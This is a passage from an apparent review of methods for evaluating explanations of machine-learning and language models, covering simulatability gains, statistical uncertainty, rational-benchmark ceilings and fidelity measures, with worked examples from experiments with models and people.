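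Strong receivers still gained in these experiments, though less. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, however, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found explanations that made strong receivers perform worse. They collected odd behaviour by language models, mostly from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. They used thousands of such investigations to test interpretability tools and to train two models to explain their own behaviour.

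Karvonen and colleagues scored the explanations by having a receiver model read the conversation and judge whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The five receivers ranged from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, the models' explanations helped none of them. After training, the explanations helped the weak receivers but lowered the accuracy of the strong ones. The researchers think this happened because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Believing such a claim does a weak receiver little harm, but it may lead a strong one to abandon a better prediction of its own.

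Another of their tests supports this. They asked models to judge a personal dispute after the user had stated an opinion about it, then asked them to explain their verdicts. The smaller trained model, with 8 billion parameters, had learned to attribute its verdicts to the user's opinion but had not learned when that explanation was true. It gave the explanation in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 82% of those where the opinion had made little or no difference.

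These results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A prediction about a patient depends on a short list of facts that the model can name, while the cause of a strange mistake in a long conversation could be almost any phrase in it. Either way, a gain measured with one weak receiver is not a good reason to give the same explanations to an expert.

### A judge with the explanation and a student without it

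An explanation can also help a receiver that sees it when predicting but not one that trains on it. Hong and Roth compared the two protocols using questions about Wikipedia passages. In the judge protocol, GPT-5 mini saw a model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. The student protocol followed that of Pruthi and colleagues, with a smaller language model as the student. The table shows the gains in exactly matching answers, in percentage points, for two of the explained models.

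| Explanation | Llama 3, judge | Llama 3, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

Quoting the most important sentence helped the judge a lot but didn't help the student. Hong and Roth attribute this to the difference between using an explanation on the spot and learning from it. Another, simpler reason is that the judge's prompt contained the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence gave it text it needed, while the student could already read the whole passage. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised the judge's accuracy on Llama 3 by 4.5 points. The sentence chosen by the attribution method raised it much more, so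 the method did contribute something, but few real users would be without the passage, as the judge was in the baseline.

This is a kind of leakage that changing the question doesn't prevent. The explanation reveals part of the material the model will use to produce its next answer, though not the answer itself. This leakage could explain why step-by-step reasoning was much better than a short justification here, but had no advantage in the yes/no experiments of Chen and colleagues or in Hong and Roth's own. Those questions came without a passage, so the reasoning had no hidden text to reveal. Leakage can't be the full explanation, though, because reasoning also helped the students, who had the passage all along.

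The right protocol depends on how the explanations will be used. The judge protocol suits someone who will have an explanation for each decision, and the student protocol suits someone who studies a model now to predict its behavior later. A gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the other. For attributions, Hong and Roth found that the rankings from the two protocols agreed only weakly or pointed in opposite directions.

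### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider can?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help mainly by providing sensible background, in which case it shouldn't matter much who writes them. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. (Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 count as separate families, although Google makes both.) Average NSG was between 30.2% and 35.9% with a model's own explanations, depending on the model family, and between 28.0% and 33.2% with the replacements. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

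The advantage is consistent but small. Without explanations, the receivers made roughly 28 mistakes per 100 predictions, so avoiding an extra 1.7% to 4.3% of those mistakes means about one more correct prediction per 100. Borrowed explanations provided about 90% of the benefit, which suggests that receivers mostly learn about the task and how models in general approach it.

One case shows what the remaining tenth can contain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude pointed to a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When asked about an employee with more education and more time in the job, the two models disagreed. All five receivers predicted the model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and wrongly when they had the other model's.

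Mayne and colleagues see the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer can't. They conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the outsider never studied the model. Claude was explaining its own answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's, so its explanation need not mention what GPT-5.2 relied on. An outsider who had seen thousands of GPT-5.2's answers might have noticed that time at the company mattered.

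The same limit applies to the comparison by Hong and Roth, who gave their judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another's answers. In all six pairings, the judge's predictions matched exactly more often, by 0.4 to 5.0 points, when it saw the reasoning of the model it was predicting. On a measure that gives partial credit, however, Mistral's reasoning was slightly better than Qwen's own for predicting Qwen's answers.

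Karvonen and colleagues trained both the target model, Qwen3-8B, and an outside model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. Both received the same 23,944 examples. If Qwen had private access to its own workings, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than Llama could, but Llama did equally well. The result was the same when both models were trained to predict Llama.

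This is the better test of whether self-knowledge is private, but it doesn't contradict the smaller finding. The models in it answered only yes or no, so it can't show whether a model's explanations are more informative than an outsider's. It also used two small models, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage might appear with more training data. Earlier results also conflict with each other. According to their review, a team led by Felix Binder found no privileged access when models had to say whether a planted hint had changed an answer, while a team led by Belinda Li found some on that kind of task, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues.

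Both findings could be correct, because a model's explanation may contain facts about the model that an outsider wouldn't guess but could learn by observing it long enough. A researcher could test this by showing an outside model many of the explained model's answers, asking it to write the explanations, and comparing the NSG of those explanations with the NSG of the model's own.

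## Estimating the gain and the largest gain possible

Many of the gains in these experiments are only a few percentage points. Whether a gain this small is real depends on the baseline, the number of items and the choice of receivers, and how good it is depends on how much the receivers could have improved.

### Choosing a baseline

The usual baseline is the same receiver without an explanation, but the measured gain can depend on what else that receiver sees. Mayne and colleagues tested this with the Qwen 3 models by also trying a baseline in which receivers didn't see the explained model's answer to the original question. With this baseline, the explanations of the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, went from seeming the least helpful in the family to seeming the most helpful. This model chose the same answer almost every time, so a receiver could learn a lot from seeing just one of its answers,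 and the gain measured against the new baseline included what receivers learned that way.

A random explanation has the right format but no relevant content. Comparing against one shows whether a gain comes from the content or just from having something extra to look at. Random explanations can themselves improve performance, as random words did for Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM student.

An explanation borrowed from another model is a harder baseline to beat, because it is fluent and usually sensible. Mayne and colleagues' test with borrowed explanations suggests that most of a gain over no explanation can come from background information that any capable model could supply. A company deciding whether to show explanations to its customers only needs the comparison with no explanation, but a researcher who claims that an explanation reveals something about a particular model also needs the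 comparison with a borrowed one.

### A gain of four points

Suppose a receiver answers 1,000 questions without explanations and gets 700 right. It then answers the same questions with explanations, correcting 90 of its errors and making 50 new ones.

| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right without explanation | 650 | 50 |
| Wrong without explanation | 90 | 210 |

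Its accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, a gain of four points. Its errors fall from 300 to 260, so δ is 0.87.

Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends estimating this uncertainty from the difference on each question. Here the difference *d* is 1 for the 90 corrected answers, −1 for the 50 new errors and 0 for the other 860. With *n* questions,

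standard error = √(Var(*d*) / *n*) = √((0.14 − 0.04²) / 1,000) = 1.18 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the gain is four points, plus or minus about 2.3. The corresponding interval for δ runs from about 0.80 to 0.94.

If the receiver had answered 1,000 questions without explanations and a different 1,000 with them, the margin would have been about 3.9 points, and the same gain would barely have been distinguishable from zero. Using the same questions makes the margin smaller because questions that are hard without explanations tend to be hard with them too, whereas one of two separate sets might be easier than the other.

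The margin also depends on how many answers change. A receiver that corrected 40 errors and made no new ones would have the same four-point gain, with a margin of 1.2 points. One that corrected 240 and made 200 new ones would have a margin of 4.1 points, which is larger than the gain. Researchers who report only the two accuracies hide this difference, which also matters in practice. A hospital might accept explanations that correct 40 diagnoses but hesitate over ones that correct 240 and make 200 correct diagnoses wrong.

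McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If the explanations made no difference, each of the 140 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split as uneven as 90 to 50 would then happen about once in 1,000 experiments. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions of the test and found that the standard exact version is too cautious.

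### Repeated answers and related questions

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so some of the 140 changes might have happened even if the receiver had answered twice without explanations. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. For questions spread evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of a score by a third compared with using one, and averaging four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

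*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that random variation in their answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions. On a 164-question programming test, the difference between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant when the analysis ignored that both had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question reduced the required difference to about eight points, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to between two and four. The same method suits comparing one language model with and without explanations.

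Related questions cause the opposite problem by making a result look more certain than it is. The 1,000 questions might come from 100 explanations with ten changed questions each, similar to the design of Chen and colleagues. An explanation that misleads the receiver on one of its ten questions will probably mislead it on others. In the extreme case, all ten would always give the same result, leaving only 100 independent results and a margin of about 7.3 points instead of 2.3. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on a real reading test with several questions per passage.

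### Ratios when the baseline is nearly perfect

Now suppose the receiver gets 980 of the 1,000 questions right without explanations. With explanations, it corrects ten errors and makes six new ones, so its errors fall from 20 to 16. The gain is 0.4 points, give or take 0.8. δ is 0.80, which looks better than the 0.87 in the first example, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.2, so the explanations might have halved the errors or increased them by a fifth. If the receiver made no errors without explanations, δ would be undefined.

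Normalised simulatability gain is 1 − δ, so it has the same weakness. Mayne and colleagues also warn that its variance grows when the receiver already predicts well.

Averaging ratios makes the problem worse. If one receiver's errors fall from 300 to 260 and another's rise from 4 to 8, their δs are 0.87 and 2. The average is 1.43, which suggests serious harm, although total errors fell from 304 to 268. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by averaging the accuracies first and calculating the ratio once.

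### Averaging over receivers

The gain from an explanation also depends on the receiver. Gemma 3 27B, for example, seemed to benefit more than the other receivers from explanations by Gemma models. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five receivers partly for this reason. The five gave mostly similar rankings of which models explained themselves best, with a score of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. Rankings based on averages over four receivers were nearly identical whichever one was left out (0.95), while those based on only two were somewhat less similar (0.86).

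An average can hide opposite effects. If three weak receivers gain six points each and two strong ones lose nine each, the average gain is zero even though every receiver's score changed. Karvonen and colleagues found this kind of split between weak and strong receivers. Researchers should report each receiver's gain as well as the average.

### Experiments with people

A researcher can clear a question from a language model's context by starting a new conversation. Wang points out that people can't completely forget what they have already thought. For example, a loan officer who has judged an application once will remember it when she sees it again with an explanation.

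She could judge one set of applications with explanations and another set without, but she may still remember what the explanations taught her. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, analyse this design for the case where half the participants start with one condition and half with the other. A researcher who combines both halves of the experiment estimates

true gain + ½ · (carryover after starting without explanations − carryover after starting with them).

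Carryover is the effect of the first condition on performance in the second. Suppose the true gain from explanations is six points. Officers who start with explanations learn something that keeps their accuracy four points higher afterward, while officers who start without them carry nothing over. The measured gain is then six points in the first half of the experiment and two in the second, because the officers now working unaided have already learned from the explanations, and the combined estimate is four points.

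Carryover does no harm if it is equal in both orders, as it might be for fatigue. This seems unlikely with explanations, because people are supposed to learn from them. Testing for unequal carryover doesn't help much. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, the test has less power to detect unequal carryover than a simple comparison of the first halves has to detect the gain. They still favour giving each person both conditions when there are good reasons to expect equal carryover.

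It is safer to give each person only one condition and compare groups, but this requires many more people because some are better at the task than others. Suppose officers' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of ten points, and each judges 50 applications per condition. An experiment with separate groups needs about 280 officers, 140 per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain. If every officer worked in both conditions, about 41 would be enough, assuming no carryover and the same gain for everyone.

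*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey, found that just over 55% of user studies compared separate groups. In *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), the median number of participants in such studies was 98. With the assumptions above, a study that split 98 people into two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was about seven points or more. A study of this size that finds no significant gain is therefore weak evidence that the explanations don't help.

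Few researchers explain how they chose the sample size for a user study. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found no justification in 88.2% of them. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% did not report a power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect a given effect.

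### The best possible score

Even a precise estimate of a gain doesn't show whether the gain is large, because that depends on the largest gain possible. A four-point gain would be excellent if the maximum were five points but disappointing if it were 30. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025; revised 2026) compares people with a perfect reasoner to find out how much the people could gain.

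Their framework starts with a decision. There is an unknown state *s*, such as whether a borrower will repay, a set of possible actions *a*, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for each combination of action and state. The perfect reasoner sees some information *v* and knows exactly how often each state goes with each piece of information. It works out the probability of every state and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Its average score over all cases is the rational benchmark:

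R(*V*) = E over *v* of [ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *v* ) ].

R(∅) is its score when it sees nothing about the individual case and must choose the same action every time. Writing *X* for everything in the case that the decision-maker can see, and *A* for people's decisions without the explanation, Guo and colleagues define:

- theoretic value = R(*X*) − R(∅)
- value beyond what people already know = R(*X*) − R(*A*)
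- behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it.

The behavioural value is the gain measured on people. The loan officer from the earlier example was right on 75 of 100 applications without the decision tree and on 74 with it. Suppose 60 of the 100 borrowers repaid, and a perfect reasoner given the applications would be right on 92, because some borrowers default for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

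| Who decides | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner without the applications | 60 |
| Officer with the tree | 74 |
| Officer without the tree | 75 |
| Perfect reasoner with the applications | 92 |

The theoretic value is 32 loans and the behavioural value is −1. The value beyond what the officer already knows is 17, provided that each of her two answers is right more often than not. The condition is needed because R(*A*) is the score a perfect reasoner would get from seeing her decisions, which can be higher than her own. If she were wrong on 80 of the 100 applications, her decisions would contain a lot of information that she was using badly, since a perfect reasoner who knew her error rate could reverse her answers and get 80 right.

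The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because researchers can check whether a task leaves room for improvement before recruiting anyone. A gain can exceed the theoretic value only if people start below R(∅). An officer who got 50 loans right would do better by always answering "repay", and telling her so might help as much as any explanation.

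Guo and colleagues demonstrated the calculation with hospital records, using them to decide who should have a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and not doing one scores 0.5. Seeing the patient's data raised the perfect reasoner's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of its score without the data. LIME, SHAP (another attribution method) and similar past cases gave the reasoner much less information on their own. The "doctors" were a set of rules applied to radiology reports, so the results aren't evidence about real doctors.

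### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

It might seem obvious that a perfect reasoner would make the best use of an explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that it would gain nothing at all, as long as it already has the input *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*, and the explanation *Z* is a fixed function of these two:

R(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = R(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The explanation can't lower the score, because the reasoner is free to ignore it. It also can't raise the score, because the program always produces the same explanation for a given application and prediction. Seeing the explanation therefore doesn't help the reasoner tell which borrowers with that application and prediction will repay. The probability of repayment stays the same, and so does the best decision. Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least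 as useful as another for every possible decision.

The same argument applies to the prediction. If the reasoner has all the model's inputs, the prediction is also a function of what the reasoner already has. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' terms, if the receiver were a perfect reasoner that still made some errors, δ would be 1 for any such explanation, however good.

Every gain from an explanation of this kind must therefore come from a limit of the receiver. That limit can be a lack of experience as well as irrationality, because the perfect reasoner also knows the exact relation between every possible input and the truth. A doctor who reasons flawlessly but has seen 500 patients doesn't know this relation, and she could learn more of it from the explanations of a model trained on a million. So Guo and colleagues overstate the point when they conclude that offering explanations to people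 assumes that those people are irrational.

The proof doesn't cover receivers that lack part of the input. For example, Hong and Roth's judge couldn't see the passage, so even a perfect reasoner without the passage could have benefited from an explanation that quoted it. The proof also doesn't cover explanations that draw on other records of the same borrower.

Guo and colleagues describe several ways an explanation can help a limited receiver. If someone takes in only a blurred version of the input, for example by overlooking a line in a long application, a highlight can draw attention to it. If someone understands the case but chooses badly under time pressure, an explanation can help them judge whether the model's prediction is likely to be correct. A person who knows nothing about the task or the model has no basis for judging a reason, so the explanation would have to give the useful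 fact directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

### Estimating the ceiling

In practice nobody knows the exact relation between inputs and truth, so Guo and colleagues estimate it from data. The estimate can easily be wrong for long texts or images. Every hotel review is different, for example, so a reasoner that had memorised which reviews were fake would score 100%. They therefore group similar cases, show the reasoner only each case's group, and check that it does about as well on cases left out of the estimate.

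Grouping the cases makes the estimated benchmark less reliable as an upper limit. Grouping discards information, which lowers the estimate, while searching for the best-scoring grouping tends to raise it. Guo and colleagues also warn that people who see the original cases rather than the groups could in principle beat the estimated benchmark.

People may also know things that aren't in the data, as a doctor does when she has met the patient. To check for this, Guo and colleagues add people's decisions to the information that the perfect reasoner receives. If its score rises, the decisions contain information that the data don't, and the higher score becomes the ceiling. The score should also reflect how bad each error is, since a missed disease may be much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. When researchers can't agree on how to weight the errors, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the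 theoretic value under many different weightings and reporting the lowest.

The largest possible gain is easier to estimate when the task is to predict a model's answers, because researchers can run the model repeatedly. Mayne and colleagues did this for two models and calculated the score of a receiver that always predicted the model's most common answer. Because the models were inconsistent, even this receiver would sometimes be wrong, and its normalised simulatability gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real receivers reached 35.6% and 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for part of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen but much less of it for Gemma.

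### Fake reviews and sentiment

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two earlier experiments with people and to a small simulated audit of a language model. One of the experiments comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Half were fake, and a simple linear model classified 87% of the reviews correctly. In each condition, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

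In the reanalysis, heatmaps that coloured the ten most important words raised accuracy by 0.10, or ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.13. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). Heatmaps that coloured random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). (Guo and colleagues describe the real heatmaps as the work of LIME, but Lai and Tan coloured words by their weights in the linear model.)

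These gains depend on which group counts as the baseline. The table gives the accuracies that Lai and Tan reported.

| Shown with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's answer | 61.9% |
| Model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Model's answer and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Model's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan's control group saw only the review. The gains in the reanalysis match a comparison with a second group, which also saw the model's answer (72.5 − 61.9 = 10.6 and 69.7 − 61.9 = 7.8). This is the right baseline for the behavioural value because only the explanation differs between the groups compared. Compared with the control, the heatmap's gain would be 21.4 points, but about half of that comes from seeing the model's answer.

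One sentence about the model's accuracy helped slightly more than the heatmap. Participants who saw only the model's answer didn't know how good the model was and often overruled it. They would have been right on 87% of the reviews if they had always followed it, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to help. Even a false statement that the model was only 50% accurate led to better results than no statement.

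The heatmaps seem to have worked mostly in this way. Participants who saw them agreed with the model on 78.7% of the reviews. If they had agreed on a random 78.7%, without any sense of when the model was wrong, they would have been right on

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%

of the reviews, which is close to the actual 72.5%. The advantage of real heatmaps over random ones is about three points, and with 1,600 answers in each group the margin of error is also about three points. So the experiment provides good evidence that heatmaps improved decisions, but little evidence that people understood the model better.

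The theoretic value is about 0.5, based on Guo and colleagues' rounded figures. People without explanations achieved roughly a fifth of it and the heatmaps added about another fifth, which left about three fifths still to gain. But a value of 0.5 means that a perfect reasoner would identify nearly every review correctly, which seems optimistic when the model itself reached 87%.

In the other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. In the reanalysis, four kinds of explanation had gains of 0.00 to 0.01 for books and −0.02 to 0.00 for beer. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence in it.

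Guo and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the explanations, which contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. They argue that their framework would have predicted this result. That may well be true, but in the other experiment random heatmaps raised accuracy by seven points even though they contain no insight into the model. An explanation's information content is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on people.

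The two experiments also differed in ways that could produce the same pattern. The fake-review model was far more accurate than unaided people, so they did better when they followed it more often, while the sentiment model was about as accurate as they were. The sentiment baseline also already included the model's confidence, whereas the fake-review baseline had no information about how reliable the model was. If the baseline were Lai and Tan's group with the accuracy statement, the heatmap's ten-point gain would be a loss of about two points. No group saw both a heatmap and the accuracy statement, so we can't tell from this experiment whether heatmaps help people who already know how good the model is.

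## Where fidelity and task gain disagree

Random heatmaps helped Lai and Tan's participants spot fake reviews, so an explanation can improve performance without being true. Experiments have found only weak support for many researchers' assumption that explanations with higher fidelity are also more useful.

### How researchers measure fidelity

For a surrogate *g* of an explained model *T*, the usual measure over *n* inputs is

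agreement = (1/*n*) · Σ 1{*g*(*x*) = *T*(*x*)}.

An attribution gives no answers of its own, so researchers test it by changing the input. Let *R* be the part of an input *x* that the attribution marks, and *s* the probability the model gives to its original answer. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, introduced two measures:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

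comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*).

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's predicted probability when its input is only the marked words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, so higher is better. Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being positive. The probability is 90% when the input is only the marked phrase, "a joy to watch", and 55% when the input is the review without it. Sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.40, both good scores.

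If the attribution gives each feature a numerical weight, a researcher can also test the weights. Let φ be the list of weights and *I* a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input. Then

infidelity = E[ (φ·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))² ].

The product φ·*I* is the drop in the model's score that the weights imply, and *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them.

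If researchers planted the pattern that matters, they can measure the fraction of the highlighted region *H* that lies in the true region *G*, |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*H*|. Another common measure is intersection over union, |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*H* ∪ *G*|, which is also lower when the highlight misses parts of *G*. If *H* and *G* are each 30 points long and share 21 of them, the first measure is 21/30, or 70%, and the second is 21/39, or 54%.

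### Strange inputs and opposite rankings

Deleting words produces texts unlike the model's training data. If a film review loses 90% of its words, the model's score may fall because the text is strange, not because the missing words mattered. Pruthi and colleagues make this objection to both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With images, something also has to replace the missing pixels, and Colin and colleagues point out that an attribution method will tend to score better if it uses the same replacement as the test in its own calculations. Some researchers retrain the model after each deletion so that incomplete images are no longer strange to it, but they are then testing a different model from the one they set out to explain.

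Scoring an explanation by its overlap with the true region avoids deleting parts of the input, but the true region is usually known only in artificial data. Even then, a model may reach high accuracy by using something other than the planted pattern, and a faithful explanation of that model would score poorly.

The measures can also contradict each other. In an invented example, a bank's model gives a blank application a 50% chance of repayment. A high income, large savings, or both raise this by 30 points, and a long-held job adds 10. An applicant with all three gets 90%. One explanation marks her income and another marks her job.

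| Marked feature | Probability from this feature alone | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Job | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Income scores higher on sufficiency, while the job scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. Her income was nearly enough to produce the model's answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it, based on her savings.

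Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that looking for one correct measure is a mistake. An explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and marking a word doesn't settle which claim is meant. A reader could take the mark to mean that the answer depends on the word, or that the word is enough for the answer. They think the explanation's purpose should decide between these readings. This seems right, but it means that readers learn little from a fidelity score unless they know which measure was used. It also lets a developer pick the measure after seeing the results.

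### LIME's first place

Pruthi and colleagues calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the same attribution methods that they had tested on students. The table sets these scores beside the gains of one student, BERT-large, which trained on 1,000 film reviews with its attention steered towards the marked words. (DeepLIFT compares each input with a neutral reference input.)

| Words marked by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Student's gain (points) |
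|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Layer conductance | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Random choice | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.2 |

LIME had the best fidelity but almost no effect on the student. DeepLIFT had worse sufficiency than random words, but it helped this student more than any other method except attention. Pruthi and colleagues think LIME did well on fidelity because it fits its weighted sum to texts with words removed, and both fidelity measures use similar texts. If so, LIME ranked first partly because of how fidelity was measured.

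Across all students, the average rank correlation between the fidelity measures and the gains was 0.39. This means they ranked about seven in ten pairs of methods in the same order, compared with five in ten by chance. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.76, depending on the student and the measure.

Rankings from different students correlated at just 0.52 with each other, so fidelity, at 0.39, was only somewhat worse than another student's results at predicting a student's ranking of the methods. Much of the disagreement comes from the gains, which vary a lot with the student receiving the explanation. With so few methods, changing LIME's rank alone would change the correlation a good deal.

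### Heatmaps and the people who read them

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested the link with people. Participants saw a photo with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap. The photos came from ImageNet, a large collection that includes many everyday objects, or from a set covering 120 dog breeds. The researchers then checked whether people did better on photos whose heatmaps scored well on three common measures of overlap.

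For Grad-CAM heatmaps on ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dog photos, and for a second heatmap method on both sets of photos, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap largely missed the object.

This is weaker evidence against fidelity than it looks. The measures compared each heatmap with a box that a person had drawn around the object, so they don't test whether the heatmap shows what the classifier used. If a classifier recognised huskies by the snow, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and score badly. The correlations also covered only photos that the classifier had labelled correctly. The right decision on those was always to accept the label, so the correlations can't show whether a better heatmap helps people catch mistakes.

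Colin and colleagues measured fidelity by deleting the pixels that a heatmap method ranked as most important, step by step, and recording how quickly the classifier's score fell. Across six methods and three tasks, this measure had little relation to how much the heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's output, and the relation may even have been negative. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best fidelity were among the least useful.

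Usefulness, measured as people's accuracy with heatmaps divided by their accuracy without them, also changed with the task. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on huskies and wolves, the highest of the six methods, while a simple method called Saliency scored 1.06. On leaves, Saliency scored 1.13 and Grad-CAM 1.10. Because the two methods changed order between tasks, no single fidelity score for each method could have predicted both results.

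The similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, which fits the researchers' explanation of why heatmaps didn't help with the foxes. But there were only three tasks, so anything else that set the fox photos apart could have produced the same pattern.

Baer and colleagues object more generally that studies of this kind can't put a difference in usefulness down to fidelity alone, because attribution methods also differ in how they look and in how much of the image they highlight. The differences in fidelity between methods were also often small. They describe other experiments with a clear effect, in which plainly wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds and architectural styles. But those experiments measured how well people did the task with the AI's help, not how well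 they understood the AI, and they compared only right explanations with wrong ones.

### Setting the correctness by hand

Baer and colleagues made explanations that looked the same and differed only in how correct they were. They recruited 200 people with university degrees and told them, falsely, that an AI was sorting curves into two classes. Each curve was a random wiggle of 200 points with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) 30 points long. The wiggle itself had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one.

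The heatmap showed where the added feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. The feature's position was random, so participants could see heatmaps during the test without the heatmaps alone revealing the class. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true feature. Each person saw heatmaps of only one quality, practised on 20 curves with the AI's answer revealed after each guess, and then predicted the AI's answer for another 20 without feedback. Afterward they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

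| Correctness of heatmaps | People | Simulation accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

There was no group without heatmaps. If such a group had done no better than guessing, with an error of 50%, fully correct heatmaps would have reduced the error to 31%, a δ of 0.62.

Correctness affected accuracy, which was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100% and 8.1 points lower than at 85%. Both differences were statistically significant. The 6.6-point difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more.

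Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which an explanation stops being useful and further errors make no difference. That is probably right for this task, but a steady decline until people are guessing would fit the results just as well. The drops in accuracy from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were about the same size, and at 70% accuracy was already close to guessing and had little room to fall. The experiment is poor evidence that people tolerate small errors in explanations, since accuracy may already have fallen at 85%.

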